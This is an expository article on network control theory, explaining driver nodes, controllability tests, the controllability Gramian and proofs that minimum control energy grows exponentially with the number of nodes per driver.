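# Exponential growth of minimum control energy in networks steered through few driver nodes

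## Driver nodes, controllability and the energy of an input

Network control theory studies how to steer a whole network by feeding external signals into a few of its nodes, called driver nodes, and relying on the links to carry their influence to the rest. The nodes may be genes, power stations, neurons, routers or people. Work by the engineer Rudolf Kalman in the 1960s provided an exact test of whether a linear network can be steered this way, and often one or a few drivers are enough. However, the input energy required can grow exponentially with the number of nodes per driver (the number of nodes divided by the number of independent input signals), so a network that is controllable in theory may take more energy to steer than is available in practice.

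### The linear model

Most of the theory starts from one equation:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the network's state at step t, a list of n numbers, one per node. Zero stands for rest, so the numbers can be negative. A is an n-by-n table of link weights. The entry in row i and column j is how strongly node j acts on node i from one step to the next, and it is zero where there is no link. The diagonal entries are self-loops, which set how much of its own value each node carries over. The list u(t) holds the input signals chosen at each step, and B records which signal enters which node, and how strongly. The continuous-time version is dx/dt = A x + B u, where A holds rates of change and integrals replace sums.

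*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) lists opinion formation among the problems that a linear model describes accurately. In this social example, each person's state is their opinion on some question, A holds the weight they give to each acquaintance, and u is what a campaigner tells the people he can reach directly. In a communication network, the state of a node is the traffic passing through it, A describes how traffic moves between nodes, and u is the traffic an operator adds or holds back at the routers under direct control.

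Most real networks are not linear. Liu and Barabási defend the linear model with the usual arguments that a nonlinear system behaves much like a linear one close to an equilibrium, and that nonlinear systems cannot be understood without first understanding linear ones.

### How many drivers a network needs

A network is controllable, in Kalman's sense, if some input takes it from any state to any other in finite time. To see what this requires, start the network at rest and feed it signals for T steps. Its state is then

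x(T) = B u(T−1) + A B u(T−2) + … + A^(T−1) B u(0)

The most recent input has not yet passed through the network's links, so it contributes B u to the state. The input before it has passed through them once and contributes A B u, and so on back to the first. The reachable states are therefore the linear combinations of the columns of B, AB, A²B, …, and powers of A from the n-th onwards add no new directions. Kalman's test places the blocks B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B side by side in a matrix and finds its rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The network is controllable if the rank is n. If the rank is lower, the reachable states are confined to a lower-dimensional subspace.

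A three-node star fails the controllability test if its hub links to two leaves, there are no self-loops, and the only signal enters the hub. Both leaves then receive the same signal, scaled by the weights of their links, so the ratio between their states never changes. Adding a second signal at either leaf makes the network controllable.

The test is hard to use on a large network. It requires every link weight, and for most real networks these are unknown. A search for the smallest set of drivers would have to test about 2ⁿ sets, and high powers of A produce numbers so large or so small that rounding errors make the computed rank unreliable. In 1974, C.-T. Lin avoided the need to know the weights. He called a network structurally controllable if at least one choice of weights for the existing links makes it controllable. Almost every other choice then does so too. The exceptions satisfy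 an exact equation between the weights, so a slight change to one weight restores controllability. By Lin's theorem, a network is structurally controllable unless it contains a node that no signal can reach or a "dilation", which is a group of nodes with more members than there are nodes and signals pointing into it, like the two leaves of the star.

*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) turned this into a fast method of counting drivers. The method finds a maximum matching, which is the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node and no two share an end node. A node is matched if one of these links ends at it. Each unmatched node needs its own signal, and if all nodes are matched, the network still needs one. A chain of any length needs one signal, at its head. A hub with three leaves needs three, because only one of its links can belong to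 the matching. The method counts independent signals, each of which may enter several nodes.

They applied the method to 37 real networks and two randomized versions of each. The first version kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links (its degrees) but rewired the links at random. The second kept only the total numbers of nodes and links. The table shows some of the results as the number of drivers divided by the number of nodes.

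| Network | Nodes | Real network | Degrees kept | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation (larger map) | 4,441 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.083 |
| US corporate ownership | 7,253 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.480 |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 0.541 | 0.200 | 0.005 |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 0.325 | 0.287 | 0.396 |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.133 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
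| Slashdot trust network | 82,168 | 0.045 | 0.278 | 0.00002 |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Gene regulation was the hardest case, with about 80 per cent of nodes needing their own signal, while one signal was enough for the 77 people of the manufacturing firm. Liu and colleagues concluded that the number of drivers depends mainly on the nodes' degrees, that sparse and uneven networks need the most drivers, and that drivers tend not to be the hubs. In a random network with many links, the share of drivers falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the mean number of links per node, incoming and outgoing together. The real networks agree well with the versions with the same degrees across six orders of magnitude, but single networks can differ greatly, as the food web and Slashdot rows show. *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree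 and Out-Degree Nodes* (Menichetti and colleagues, 2014) later narrowed the claim. In random networks, the nodes with very few incoming or outgoing links are decisive, and changing the minimum degrees can drastically alter the number of drivers, whatever the rest of the distribution.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised the main objection within weeks, in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. They accepted the mathematics but disputed an assumption. The maps that Liu and his co-authors used mostly lack self-loops, and in continuous time a node without a self-loop keeps its value forever unless a neighbour changes it. Few real things behave like that, since proteins degrade, neurons return to their baseline and animals die. The eigenvalues of A also add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so if those entries are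 all zero, the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts and the network could never settle back to rest by itself.

If every node has its own decay rate, every node has a self-loop. These self-loops form a perfect matching, so the number of independent signals needed drops to one for any network. Cowan and colleagues prove this by connecting a single signal to all nodes, setting all links between nodes to zero and making the decay rates different from one another. That network is controllable, and if one choice of weights gives controllability, almost every choice does. In a second proposition, they show that it is enough to connect the signal to a smallest set of nodes from which directed paths lead to all the others. In a strongly connected network, where a directed path runs from every node to every other, any single node is such a set. In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and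 Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) state that any one node of a strongly connected network with self-loops makes it generically controllable, which contradicts the conclusions of 2011.

Liu and Barabási reply that the proof treats the decay rates as independent. If all nodes decay at exactly the same rate, the rank in Kalman's test is the same as with no self-loops, and so is the number of drivers. In their calculations with identical self-loops, the number of drivers is lowest when half the nodes have a loop and returns to its starting value when all of them do.

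The two camps disagree about which numbers in A are free to vary. Cowan and his co-authors are probably right for most natural systems, because it would be a strange coincidence if thousands of decay rates were exactly equal. But they call their own conclusion, that one input controls everything, "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks", and take it as a sign that structural controllability is the wrong thing to compute. They argue that what matters in practice is whether a network is *almost* uncontrollable, so that some states can be reached only with an excessively large input.

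Cowan and colleagues add a limit that does not depend on size. Controllability means that the network can be driven to the target state at some moment, but it will then move away unless that state is an equilibrium. Holding several quantities at chosen values indefinitely requires at least as many independent inputs as quantities.

### The energy of an input

Kalman's definition puts no bound on the input u. A target counts as reachable whether it requires an input of a millionth of a unit or a trillion units, and the matrix rank used to test controllability is the same in both cases. Real inputs are limited by, for example, a generator's maximum output, a drug's maximum dose or a campaign's budget. One of Pasqualetti and colleagues' main criticisms of the earlier work is that it ignores these limits, since a network may be controllable through any single node even when no available actuator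 could deliver the signal.

The standard measure of an input's size is its energy, the sum of the squared signals over all steps and drivers, or the integral of the squares in continuous time. The name comes from electrical engineering. When a voltage source drives a simple resistive circuit, the integral of the squared voltage is proportional to the energy the circuit dissipates. In other systems, input energy need not be physical energy. A rocket's fuel use scales with thrust, not its square, and Liu and Barabási note that in biological and social systems the quantity represents effort rather than physical energy. Because the signals are squared, one large push has more input energy than several small ones with the same total.

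Many inputs lead to the same target, and the interesting one is the cheapest. Stack all the signals, latest first, into one long list U, and call the side-by-side matrix of Kalman's test C, now with T blocks. Then x(T) = C U. The controllability Gramian is the matrix

W = C C' = B B' + A B B' A' + … + A^(T−1) B B' (A')^(T−1)

where the prime turns rows into columns. Each term contains the effect at time T of signals sent a certain number of steps before. W has an inverse exactly when the network is controllable in T steps.

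Now try the input U* = C' W⁻¹ x, where x is the target. It arrives, because C U* = C C' W⁻¹ x = x. Any other input that also arrives must be U* + D, where D is some list of signals with no net effect at time T, so that C D = 0. The two parts are perpendicular, since the product of U* with D is x' W⁻¹ C D, which is zero. By Pythagoras the energy of the other input is the energy of U* plus the energy of D, and so it can never be lower. Written out step by step, the least-energy input is

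u*(t) = B' (A')^(T−t−1) W⁻¹ x

and its energy is x' W⁻¹ C C' W⁻¹ x, which shortens to

**minimum control energy = x' W⁻¹ x**

This formula applies to every target, and it has the same form in continuous time. It also keeps that form when the network does not start at rest, except that the target is replaced by the difference between the target and the state the network would have reached without any input.

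The worst case follows from the shape of W. It is a symmetric matrix, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, each with its eigenvalue λ, and all the eigenvalues are positive if the network is controllable. Write a target of length one as a mixture of these eigenvectors, with shares c₁, …, cₙ whose squares add up to one. Its cost is c₁²/λ₁ + … + cₙ²/λₙ, a weighted average of the numbers 1/λ. An average cannot exceed its largest member. The dearest target of length one is therefore the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and the worst-case energy is

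**worst-case energy = 1/λ_min(W)**

while the cheapest target costs 1 over the largest eigenvalue.

The states that one unit of energy can reach are those with x' W⁻¹ x ≤ 1, and they fill an ellipsoid around the rest state. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of W, and the half-length of each axis is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. If the network is uncontrollable, which Kalman's test detects, the ellipsoid is completely flat in at least one direction. The ellipsoid of a controllable network has full dimension but can still be very thin, and the smallest eigenvalue measures how thin it is.

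Other summaries of W include the average energy needed to reach a random target of length one, which is the sum of the 1/λ divided by n, and the determinant, which grows with the volume of the ellipsoid. Some researchers use the trace of W, the sum of its eigenvalues, because it is easy to maximise. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn against it, since a set of drivers can give a large trace and still leave the network uncontrollable. They use the worst case instead, which is a severe measure because it describes only the direction that needs the most energy and ignores how many directions need little.

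The minimum energy also depends on the time allowed. A longer horizon adds terms to W and never raises the energy needed, because an operator with extra time can always wait before starting. In a stable network, one whose state decays to rest without input, the effects of early inputs fade and W approaches a limit, so beyond a certain horizon extra time saves almost no energy.

### Two nodes and one signal

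The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two nodes and a single signal that enters both:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.6 x₂(t) + u(t)

Suppose two people listen to the same broadcaster, and the first keeps half of her opinion from one day to the next while the second keeps 60 per cent. This network is stable. It is also symmetric, meaning that every link has the same weight in both directions, which is trivially true here because the two nodes are not linked. Like every symmetric network, it is normal, meaning that the eigenvectors of A are perpendicular. Non-normal networks can amplify a signal for a time before it dies away.

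The system passes Kalman's test because the columns of C, (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.6), are linearly independent. Over a long horizon, the entries of W are sums of geometric series: 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.333 for the first node, 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.563 for the second, and 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.429 off the diagonal. The eigenvalues of W are about 2.88 and 0.0148.

Among target states at distance one from rest, the one that needs the least energy moves the two nodes in the same direction, to about 0.68 and 0.73, and takes 1/2.88, or about 0.35. The one that needs the most moves them in opposite directions, to about 0.73 and −0.68, and takes 1/0.0148, or about 68, which is nearly 200 times as much. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy fill an ellipse with half-axes of 1.70 and 0.12.

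The least-energy inputs show why one target takes much more energy than the other. For the low-energy target, the input builds up gently and never exceeds half a unit. For the high-energy target, it is negative for many steps, falling to about −4.1, and then jumps to +3.8 at the last step. The second node retains more of the effect of the negative inputs, so the final jump lifts the first node above zero but leaves the second below it. The negative and positive effects almost entirely cancel, so large inputs produce only a small net change. Even an ordinary target can require a lot of energy. Moving the first node by one unit while the second ends at zero takes an energy of about 37.

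If each node receives a separate signal, W is diagonal, with entries 1.333 and 1.563, and the worst-case energy falls from 68 to 0.75.

Suppose we keep the single signal but make the two nodes' decay rates more similar. If the second node keeps 51 per cent of its value instead of 60, the network is still controllable, and the worst-case energy is about 8,300. If both nodes keep exactly half, no input of any size can control them independently. This example illustrates the dispute about self-loops. Cowan and his co-authors showed that one signal is sufficient when the decay rates are unequal, but the closer the rates are, the more energy is needed.

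## Proofs that few drivers make the energy grow exponentially

In the two-node example, the energy was high because the two nodes were nearly alike. It can also be high just because each signal has to steer many nodes. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo proved this for a broad class of networks, starting with a chain for which the calculation takes a few lines.

### A one-way chain

Pasqualetti and colleagues consider a chain of n nodes in which each node passes half of its value to the next node at every step and retains none of it. A single signal enters the first node. A signal of size 1 shrinks to 1/2 by the second node, 1/4 by the third and (1/2)^(n−1) by the last.

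In Kalman's matrix, the column B puts the latest signal on node 1, the column A B puts half of the previous signal on node 2, and so on. Each signal therefore affects exactly one node at time T, and the network passes Kalman's test at every length. W is diagonal, with entries 1, 1/4, 1/16, …, 1/4^(n−1). Moving the last node by one unit while all the others end at zero takes an energy of 4^(n−1), which is 262,144 for 10 nodes and about 2.7 × 10¹¹ for 20. The input that uses the least energy is a single pulse, timed to reach the last node at time T. It must enter the chain with size 512 for 10 nodes and 524,288 for 20. Extra time does not reduce the energy, because any earlier signal has already left the chain.

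Each link added to this chain halves the signal and so quadruples the energy. If the link weights are 1 instead of 1/2, the signal doesn't fade. Olshevsky (2015), in *Eigenvalue clustering, control energy, and logarithmic capacity*, points out that all eigenvalues of W then equal 1, so every target of length one takes one unit of energy, however long the chain is. A proof for general networks therefore has to use something other than distance from the driver node.

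### The general bound

The bound of Pasqualetti and colleagues rests on the eigenvalues of A. Each eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector, which is a pattern of node values that keeps its shape from one step to the next and only changes in size. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks to 90 per cent at each step, one with an eigenvalue near zero disappears almost at once, and one with an eigenvalue above 1 grows. (Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the pattern also oscillates, and what matters is the absolute value.) Their theorem is

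**λ_min(W) ≤ cond(V)² · μ^(2(⌈n_μ/m⌉ − 1)) / (1 − μ²)**

Here m is the number of drivers, each with its own signal. The threshold μ can be any number below 1 that is at least the smallest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and n_μ is the number of eigenvalues whose absolute value is at most μ. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. V is the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of A, and its condition number cond(V) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which V stretches a vector. For a normal network, we can choose perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, which makes cond(V) equal to 1. cond(V) is large if some eigenvectors are nearly parallel.

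The worst-case energy is 1/λ_min(W), so the theorem gives a minimum for it:

**worst-case energy ≥ (1 − μ²) / (cond(V)² · μ^(2(⌈n_μ/m⌉ − 1)))**

Since μ is below 1, this minimum grows exponentially with n_μ/m, the number of quickly fading patterns per driver. It holds for every horizon T, so allowing more time does not bring the energy below it.

### Why the bound holds

Take a normal network of 100 nodes with one driver, and suppose that every pattern shrinks to 90 per cent or less at each step. The last 99 signals contribute multiples of 99 vectors, B, A B, …, A⁹⁸ B. Combinations of 99 vectors cannot fill a space of 100 dimensions, so some direction y is perpendicular to all of them. The last 99 signals therefore cannot move the state along y, and any movement in that direction has to come from earlier signals. Those signals have been through the network at least 99 times and have shrunk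 to at most 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, of their original size.

The general proof has the same two parts. With m drivers, the last s steps of input contribute at most s × m independent vectors. Let s be ⌈n_μ/m⌉ − 1, the number in the exponent, which is the largest s for which s × m is less than n_μ. Then some target y of length one, made up only of patterns that shrink by a factor of μ or more, is perpendicular to all of these vectors, so the last s steps of input cannot change the state's component along y.

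A signal that has been through the network τ times moves the state along y by at most μ^τ times its own size. To arrive at y, these contributions have to add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most the square root of the input energy times the square root of

μ^(2s) + μ^(2s+2) + μ^(2s+4) + … = μ^(2s) / (1 − μ²)

The energy is therefore at least (1 − μ²)/μ^(2s), which is the theorem for a normal network.

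If the network is not normal, the same argument works in coordinates whose axes are the eigenvectors. Changing to these coordinates enlarges the input by at most the stretch of V⁻¹, and changing back enlarges the state by at most the stretch of V. The product of these two factors, squared, is cond(V)². Pasqualetti and his co-authors reach the final inequality slightly differently, using the Bauer–Fike theorem, which limits how far a matrix's eigenvalues can move when the matrix is perturbed. Both proofs leave out the patterns with eigenvalues above μ, so the bound also applies to unstable networks, provided that enough of their patterns fade.

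The counting argument implies that many targets need high energy, not just one. In the network of 100 nodes, the last 50 signals span at most 50 dimensions. That leaves at least 50 dimensions that only older signals can reach, and every target of length one in those dimensions takes an energy of at least about 7,000.

### Stable symmetric networks

A stable symmetric network has cond(V) = 1 and eigenvalues that are all below 1 in absolute value. If we set μ to the largest of these absolute values, all n eigenvalues count, and the minimum energy depends only on μ and the number of nodes per driver. The table gives some values of this energy.

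| Nodes per driver | Largest eigenvalue 0.5 | Largest eigenvalue 0.9 | Largest eigenvalue 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁵ | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 5,800 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 0.15 |
| 200 | 4.8 × 10¹¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10⁶⁰¹ | 5.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁷ |

Suppose a network has a largest eigenvalue of 0.9 and one driver. Reaching the target that takes the most energy requires at least 2.2 × 10⁸ units for 100 nodes and at least 3.1 × 10¹⁷ for 200 nodes. With ten drivers, the lower bound for 100 nodes falls to 1.3 units.

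These are lower bounds, so small values carry little information. If every node is a driver, the worst-case energy over a long horizon is 1 − λ², where λ is the eigenvalue of A closest to zero, so it is never above 1. A bound of 1.3 therefore means only that this proof cannot rule out ten drivers, not that ten are enough. Most of the right-hand column is uninformative for the same reason.

Pasqualetti and colleagues checked the bound on a ring of 20 nodes by searching all sets of drivers of each size and comparing the best one with the formula. They report that the bound falls further below the true energy as the largest eigenvalue rises. In *Controllability of Large-Scale Networks* (2023), Baggio and Zampieri later derived the growth rate itself for networks with a single input.

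### How many drivers a fixed budget requires

We can also turn the theorem around and ask how many drivers are needed if the energy must stay within a budget. Suppose that λ_min(W) has to be at least ε, so that no target of length one takes more than 1/ε. Taking logarithms in the theorem and solving for m gives

m ≥ n_μ · 2 ln(1/μ) / (ln(1/ε) + ln(cond(V)² / (μ²(1 − μ²))))

The fraction on the right does not contain n, so if n_μ grows in proportion to the number of nodes, the number of drivers must too. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the budget, so even a huge increase in the budget reduces the required number of drivers relatively little.

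Pasqualetti and colleagues work this out for a ring in which each node's next value is the average of its own value and those of its two neighbours. It could be a circle of people who each move to the average opinion of themselves and the people on either side. One eigenvalue is exactly 1, because a shared opinion never fades, but at least (n − 1)/2 of the eigenvalues are no larger than 1/3. With μ = 1/3, the number of drivers must be at least

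m ≥ (n − 1) · ln 3 / (ln(1/ε) + ln(81/8))

For a budget of 100, or ε = 0.01, this is about 16 per cent of the nodes, so a ring of 1,000 people needs at least 159 drivers. Kalman's test requires only two, which can be any two neighbours, whatever the size of the ring. The share of nodes that must be drivers is still nearly 7 per cent for a budget of a million and nearly 4 per cent for a budget of a trillion.

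The result does not require a symmetric network. Another of the paper's examples is a line in which each node keeps a third of its own value, odd-numbered nodes take up a sixth of each neighbour's value, and even-numbered nodes take up two thirds. The condition number of this network is 2 at any length, which changes the constant in the formula slightly. A budget of 100 then requires drivers at no fewer than 13 per cent of the nodes.

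Increasing the number of drivers in proportion to the number of nodes can also be enough to keep the energy bounded. In a more strongly damped ring, where each node takes a sixth of its own value and a sixth of each neighbour's, Pasqualetti and his co-authors cut the ring into equal blocks and put a driver at both ends of each block. Neighbouring blocks can influence a block only through its ends, where the drivers can cancel that influence, so the operator can steer each block as a small separate network. In their calculations, adding more blocks of the same size left the worst-case energy unchanged. Placing the same number of drivers at random did not achieve this.

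The same mathematics applies to sensors. An observer who reads the values of a few nodes over time can in principle work out the state of the whole network, but in a stable symmetric network some states produce a reading whose strength falls exponentially with the number of nodes per sensor. Any measurement noise would probably hide these states from the observer.

### One signal sent to many nodes

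The theorem assumes that each signal enters a single node with strength 1, but the bound also applies to inputs that reach many nodes at once, such as a broadcast or a change in a country's interest rate.

Each step of a single signal still contributes one vector, however many nodes the signal reaches, so the counting in the proof is unchanged, but the size of that vector changes. If the signal enters k nodes with strength 1, the squared length of its column in B is k. The bound on λ_min(W) is then k times as large, and the resulting bound on the minimum energy is k times smaller. Olshevsky's bounds, which hold for any input matrix, contain the corresponding factor, the sum of the squares of all entries of B.

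So for 100 nodes with a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, broadcasting to every node instead of one lowers the minimum energy from 2.2 × 10⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁶. For 200 nodes it falls from 3.1 × 10¹⁷ to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The reduction is proportional to the number of nodes that receive the broadcast, while the energy grows exponentially with the size of the network. Doubling the broadcast's strength also has a limited effect, dividing the energy by four. Only more independent signals change the exponent.

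In one example, 100 people never talk to each other and all listen to one broadcaster. Each keeps a different share of their opinion from day to day, and nobody keeps more than 90 per cent. This is the discrete-time version of the network that Cowan and colleagues used to prove that one signal is enough for controllability. Every listener hears the broadcaster directly, so distance plays no part, but some combination of opinions still takes at least 2.2 million units of energy to reach.

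The true figure for such an audience is far higher. For the two listeners in the earlier example, who keep 50 and 60 per cent, the formula gives a minimum of 0.9, but the worst-case energy is 68. The formula depends on how fast the effects fade but not on how similar the two rates are.

### Earlier results on the eigenvalues of Gramians

Numerical analysts had seen the same phenomenon some years earlier. For a stable network in continuous time, the Gramian W over an infinite horizon solves the Lyapunov equation A W + W A' = −B B'. Engineers solve this equation to replace a large model, for example of a circuit, with a smaller one that behaves almost identically. W has n² entries, too many to store for a large system, but in practice its eigenvalues fell so quickly when there were few inputs that a small number of columns described it almost perfectly.

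Penzl, in *Eigenvalue Decay Bounds for Solutions of Lyapunov Equations* (2000), proved this for symmetric networks. Let κ be the fastest decay rate in the network divided by the slowest, and list the eigenvalues of W from largest to smallest. With m inputs, for any k such that mk is less than n,

λ_(mk+1)(W) / λ_1(W) ≤ [product over j = 0, …, k−1 of (κ^((2j+1)/2k) − 1) / (κ^((2j+1)/2k) + 1)]²

With κ = 100 and one input, the 11th eigenvalue is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the largest, and the 21st is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. With two inputs, the same limits apply to the 21st and 41st eigenvalues. The number of directions an operator can reach with reasonable energy is thus roughly proportional to the number of inputs. The proof also resembles the later one. Penzl runs k rounds of an iterative method, each adding at most m dimensions to an approximation of W, and shows that the remaining error is small.

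One of his examples is a rod cut into 100 pieces, with heat applied at one end. κ is about 16,000, and by his formula the smallest eigenvalue is at most about 2 × 10⁻²² of the largest. So the temperature pattern that needs the most input energy takes at least 4 × 10²¹ times as much as the one that needs the least.

Penzl's method depends on symmetry. Antoulas, Sorensen and Zhou (2002), in *On the decay rate of Hankel singular values and related issues*, removed this restriction with an estimate that uses all the eigenvalues of A, not only the extreme ones. When the eigenvalues are real, every pair of decay rates a and b contributes a factor ((a − b)/(a + b))². It is 1/9 for rates of 1 and 2, and 1/441 for rates of 1 and 1.1. The factor is smaller when the rates are closer, which matches the two-node example, where the similarity between the nodes made the control energy large. However, the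 estimate is multiplied by the square of the condition number of the eigenvectors, and they warn that this can make it useless in a strongly non-normal network.

Pasqualetti and colleagues say their result agrees with this work. Olshevsky credits them with the first result he knows of that connects eigenvalue clustering to minimum control energy. Their main additions were a formula in terms of driver nodes and the conclusion that keeping the energy within a fixed limit requires a number of drivers proportional to the size of the network.

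The same questions remain open for physical media, which have infinitely many degrees of freedom. Cutting the rod into finer pieces raises κ and slows the decay in Penzl's formula. *On the eigenvalue decay of solutions to operator Lyapunov equations* (Grubisic and Kressner, 2014) shows that for a class of such systems the k-th eigenvalue falls exponentially in the square root of k, which is slower than exponentially in k. *Eigenvalue bounds for the Gramian operator of the heat equation* (Lazar and Zuazua, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the decay.

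### Conditions on the bound

Pasqualetti and colleagues' theorem gives a strong bound only if many eigenvalues lie well below 1. When the patterns hardly fade, old signals remain useful, and the formula may give a minimum energy below 1 even with 100 nodes per driver. The bound is also weaker when the time steps are shorter. A pattern that shrinks to 90 per cent of its size in a day shrinks only to 99 per cent in a little over two hours, and an operator who can change the signal every two hours has many more signals to work with than one who can change it daily.

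Olshevsky showed that steering takes a lot of energy if the effects of old signals closely resemble those of later ones, even when the old signals have not faded. A signal that has been through the network k times contributes A^k B, where A^k multiplies the part of B along each eigenvector by the k-th power of its eigenvalue. If a polynomial of degree below k almost equals x^k at every eigenvalue, then A^k B is almost a combination of B, A B, …, A^(k−1) B and adds almost no new direction. One such polynomial stays within 2^(1−k) of x^k everywhere between −1 and 1.

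A symmetric network of 100 nodes with one driver needs at least 100 steps to be controllable. If its eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1, Olshevsky's formula gives a worst-case energy of at least 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, for control in 100 steps. This lower bound rises as the eigenvalues get closer together. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1, it grows roughly 400-fold with each added node.

More time lowers the energy in this case, but slowly. For a symmetric network of 10,000 nodes with at least half its eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and one input column of length one, his second theorem shows that the energy is at least about 10³⁷ over 250,000 steps and about 6,300 over a million steps. In general, the energy remains very high until the number of steps approaches the square of the number of nodes per driver.

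Another condition concerns cond(V). Some factor of this kind is unavoidable, because the eigenvalues of A alone do not determine the energy. Penzl proved that for practically any set of eigenvalues of a stable network, and any Gramian, there is a network with one input that has both. In the extreme case of the chain with link weights of 1, all the eigenvalues are zero but there is only one eigenvector, so V has no inverse and the theorem does not apply. Changing the chain slightly can give it n linearly independent eigenvectors, but they are almost parallel, so cond(V) is very large.

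The minimum energy still grows exponentially even if cond(V) is large, as long as cond(V) grows more slowly than the other factor shrinks. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reviews a version of the bound for networks that become symmetric once each node's value is measured in suitable units. This version replaces cond(V)² with the ratio of the largest to the smallest link weight, raised to twice the network's diameter. The diameter is the number of links on the shortest path between the two nodes farthest apart. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest and the diameter is six, this correction lowers the bound by a factor of 10¹². With μ = 0.9, about 131 additional nodes per driver make up for this. Many large networks have small diameters, so the correction probably matters little as they grow. In a long line or ring, the diameter grows with the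 number of nodes, so the correction can cancel the bound's exponential growth. Some directional rings can be steered from one driver with energy that stays bounded as nodes are added.

A large cond(V) also does not guarantee that a network is easy to steer. Baker, Embree and Sabino (2014), in *Fast singular value decay for Lyapunov solutions with nonnormal coefficients*, give an example with two nodes that both decay at rate 1, where the second influences the first with weight α. When the input is chosen to make the two eigenvalues of W as equal as possible, the ratio of the smaller to the larger is α²/4 for α up to 2 and 4/α² for larger α. At α = 2, all targets of length one take the same energy, but at α = 20 the hardest target takes 100 times as much as the easiest. The existing bounds do not capture this renewed spread in energy because they only weaken as the network becomes less normal.

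The theorem also requires the network to reach its target exactly, and it concerns the target that takes the most energy. If the final state may miss that target, y in the proof, by a tenth of the target's length, the minimum energy in a normal network falls by only 19 per cent. For other targets, allowing some error can save much more. Suppose we want to move all the nodes of the 10-node chain equally, to a state of length one. Reaching that state exactly takes an energy of about 35,000, nearly all of it to move the last few nodes. If we leave the last five nodes at rest, the first five still arrive exactly, and the energy falls to 34.

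## What sets the growth rate, and which networks escape it

The theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues gives a lower bound on the control energy but not its exact growth rate. Later results give the exact rate for some networks and identify networks that one driver node can steer with energy that stays bounded as nodes are added.

### Eigenvalues that lie close together

In the two-node example, the energy rose as the two decay rates came closer, and with equal rates the network was uncontrollable. Olshevsky extended this to networks of any size. He measures how close together the eigenvalues lie by the logarithmic capacity of the region of the complex plane that contains them. If two points are drawn independently from the same probability distribution over the region, the capacity is the largest geometric mean distance between them that any choice of distribution can give. It equals the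 radius for a disc and a quarter of the length for a line segment.

When a normal network with one driver has to reach its target in the fewest possible steps, each added node multiplies the worst-case energy by at least about 1/capacity². In a non-normal network, the bound is weaker by the factor cond(V)², as before. The table applies the 1/capacity² factor to several regions.

| Region containing the eigenvalues | Capacity | Minimum growth in energy per added node |
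|---|---|---|
| Between 0.8 and 1 | 0.05 | 400-fold |
| Between 0.9 and 1, or between −1 and −0.9 | 0.22 | 21-fold |
| Between 5 and 6 | 0.25 | 16-fold |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| Disc of radius 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2-fold |
| Disc of radius 1 | 1 | none |

A region's capacity does not depend on where it lies in the plane, and it is at most half the region's diameter. The energy therefore grows exponentially whenever the region is less than 2 across, even if the network is highly unstable. For example, if the eigenvalues lie between 5 and 6, every push grows at least fivefold per step, but the patterns all grow at similar rates, so an operator with little time cannot separate them.

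These figures hold only for the shortest horizon. A longer horizon lowers the energy, and if every pattern grows by itself, the energy needed to leave the rest state falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

The last row of the table matters because some normal networks do have eigenvalues spread around the unit circle. Consider a one-way ring in which each node passes its whole value to the next and keeps nothing. Its n eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. A single driver can feed in n signals, one per step, and after n steps each node holds a different signal. W is then the identity matrix, so reaching any target of length one takes one unit of energy, whatever the size of the ring. If the operator lets the signals go round k times and adds to them on each lap, the energy falls to 1/k.

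The ring avoids exponential growth because the signal loses no strength as it passes from node to node. If each link passes on only 90 per cent of the signal, the worst-case control energy for 100 nodes is about 1.1 × 10⁹.

### The exact rate for a single input

For continuous time and one input, we can go beyond minimum values. In continuous time, the real part of an eigenvalue is a rate of growth, or of decay if it is negative, and the imaginary part is a frequency of oscillation. Baggio and Zampieri (2022), in *Worst-case control energy of single-input network systems*, base their estimates on writing the Gramian of a stable network as

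W = Q C Q', with C_ij = −1 / (λ_i + λ̄_j)

where λ̄ is the complex conjugate of λ. The columns of Q are the eigenvectors of A, each scaled by how strongly the input excites it. C depends on nothing but the eigenvalues. It is a Cauchy matrix, a type whose inverse has an explicit formula, and the i-th diagonal entry of that inverse is

2 |Re λ_i| · [product over all j ≠ i of |λ_i + λ̄_j|² / |λ_i − λ_j|²]

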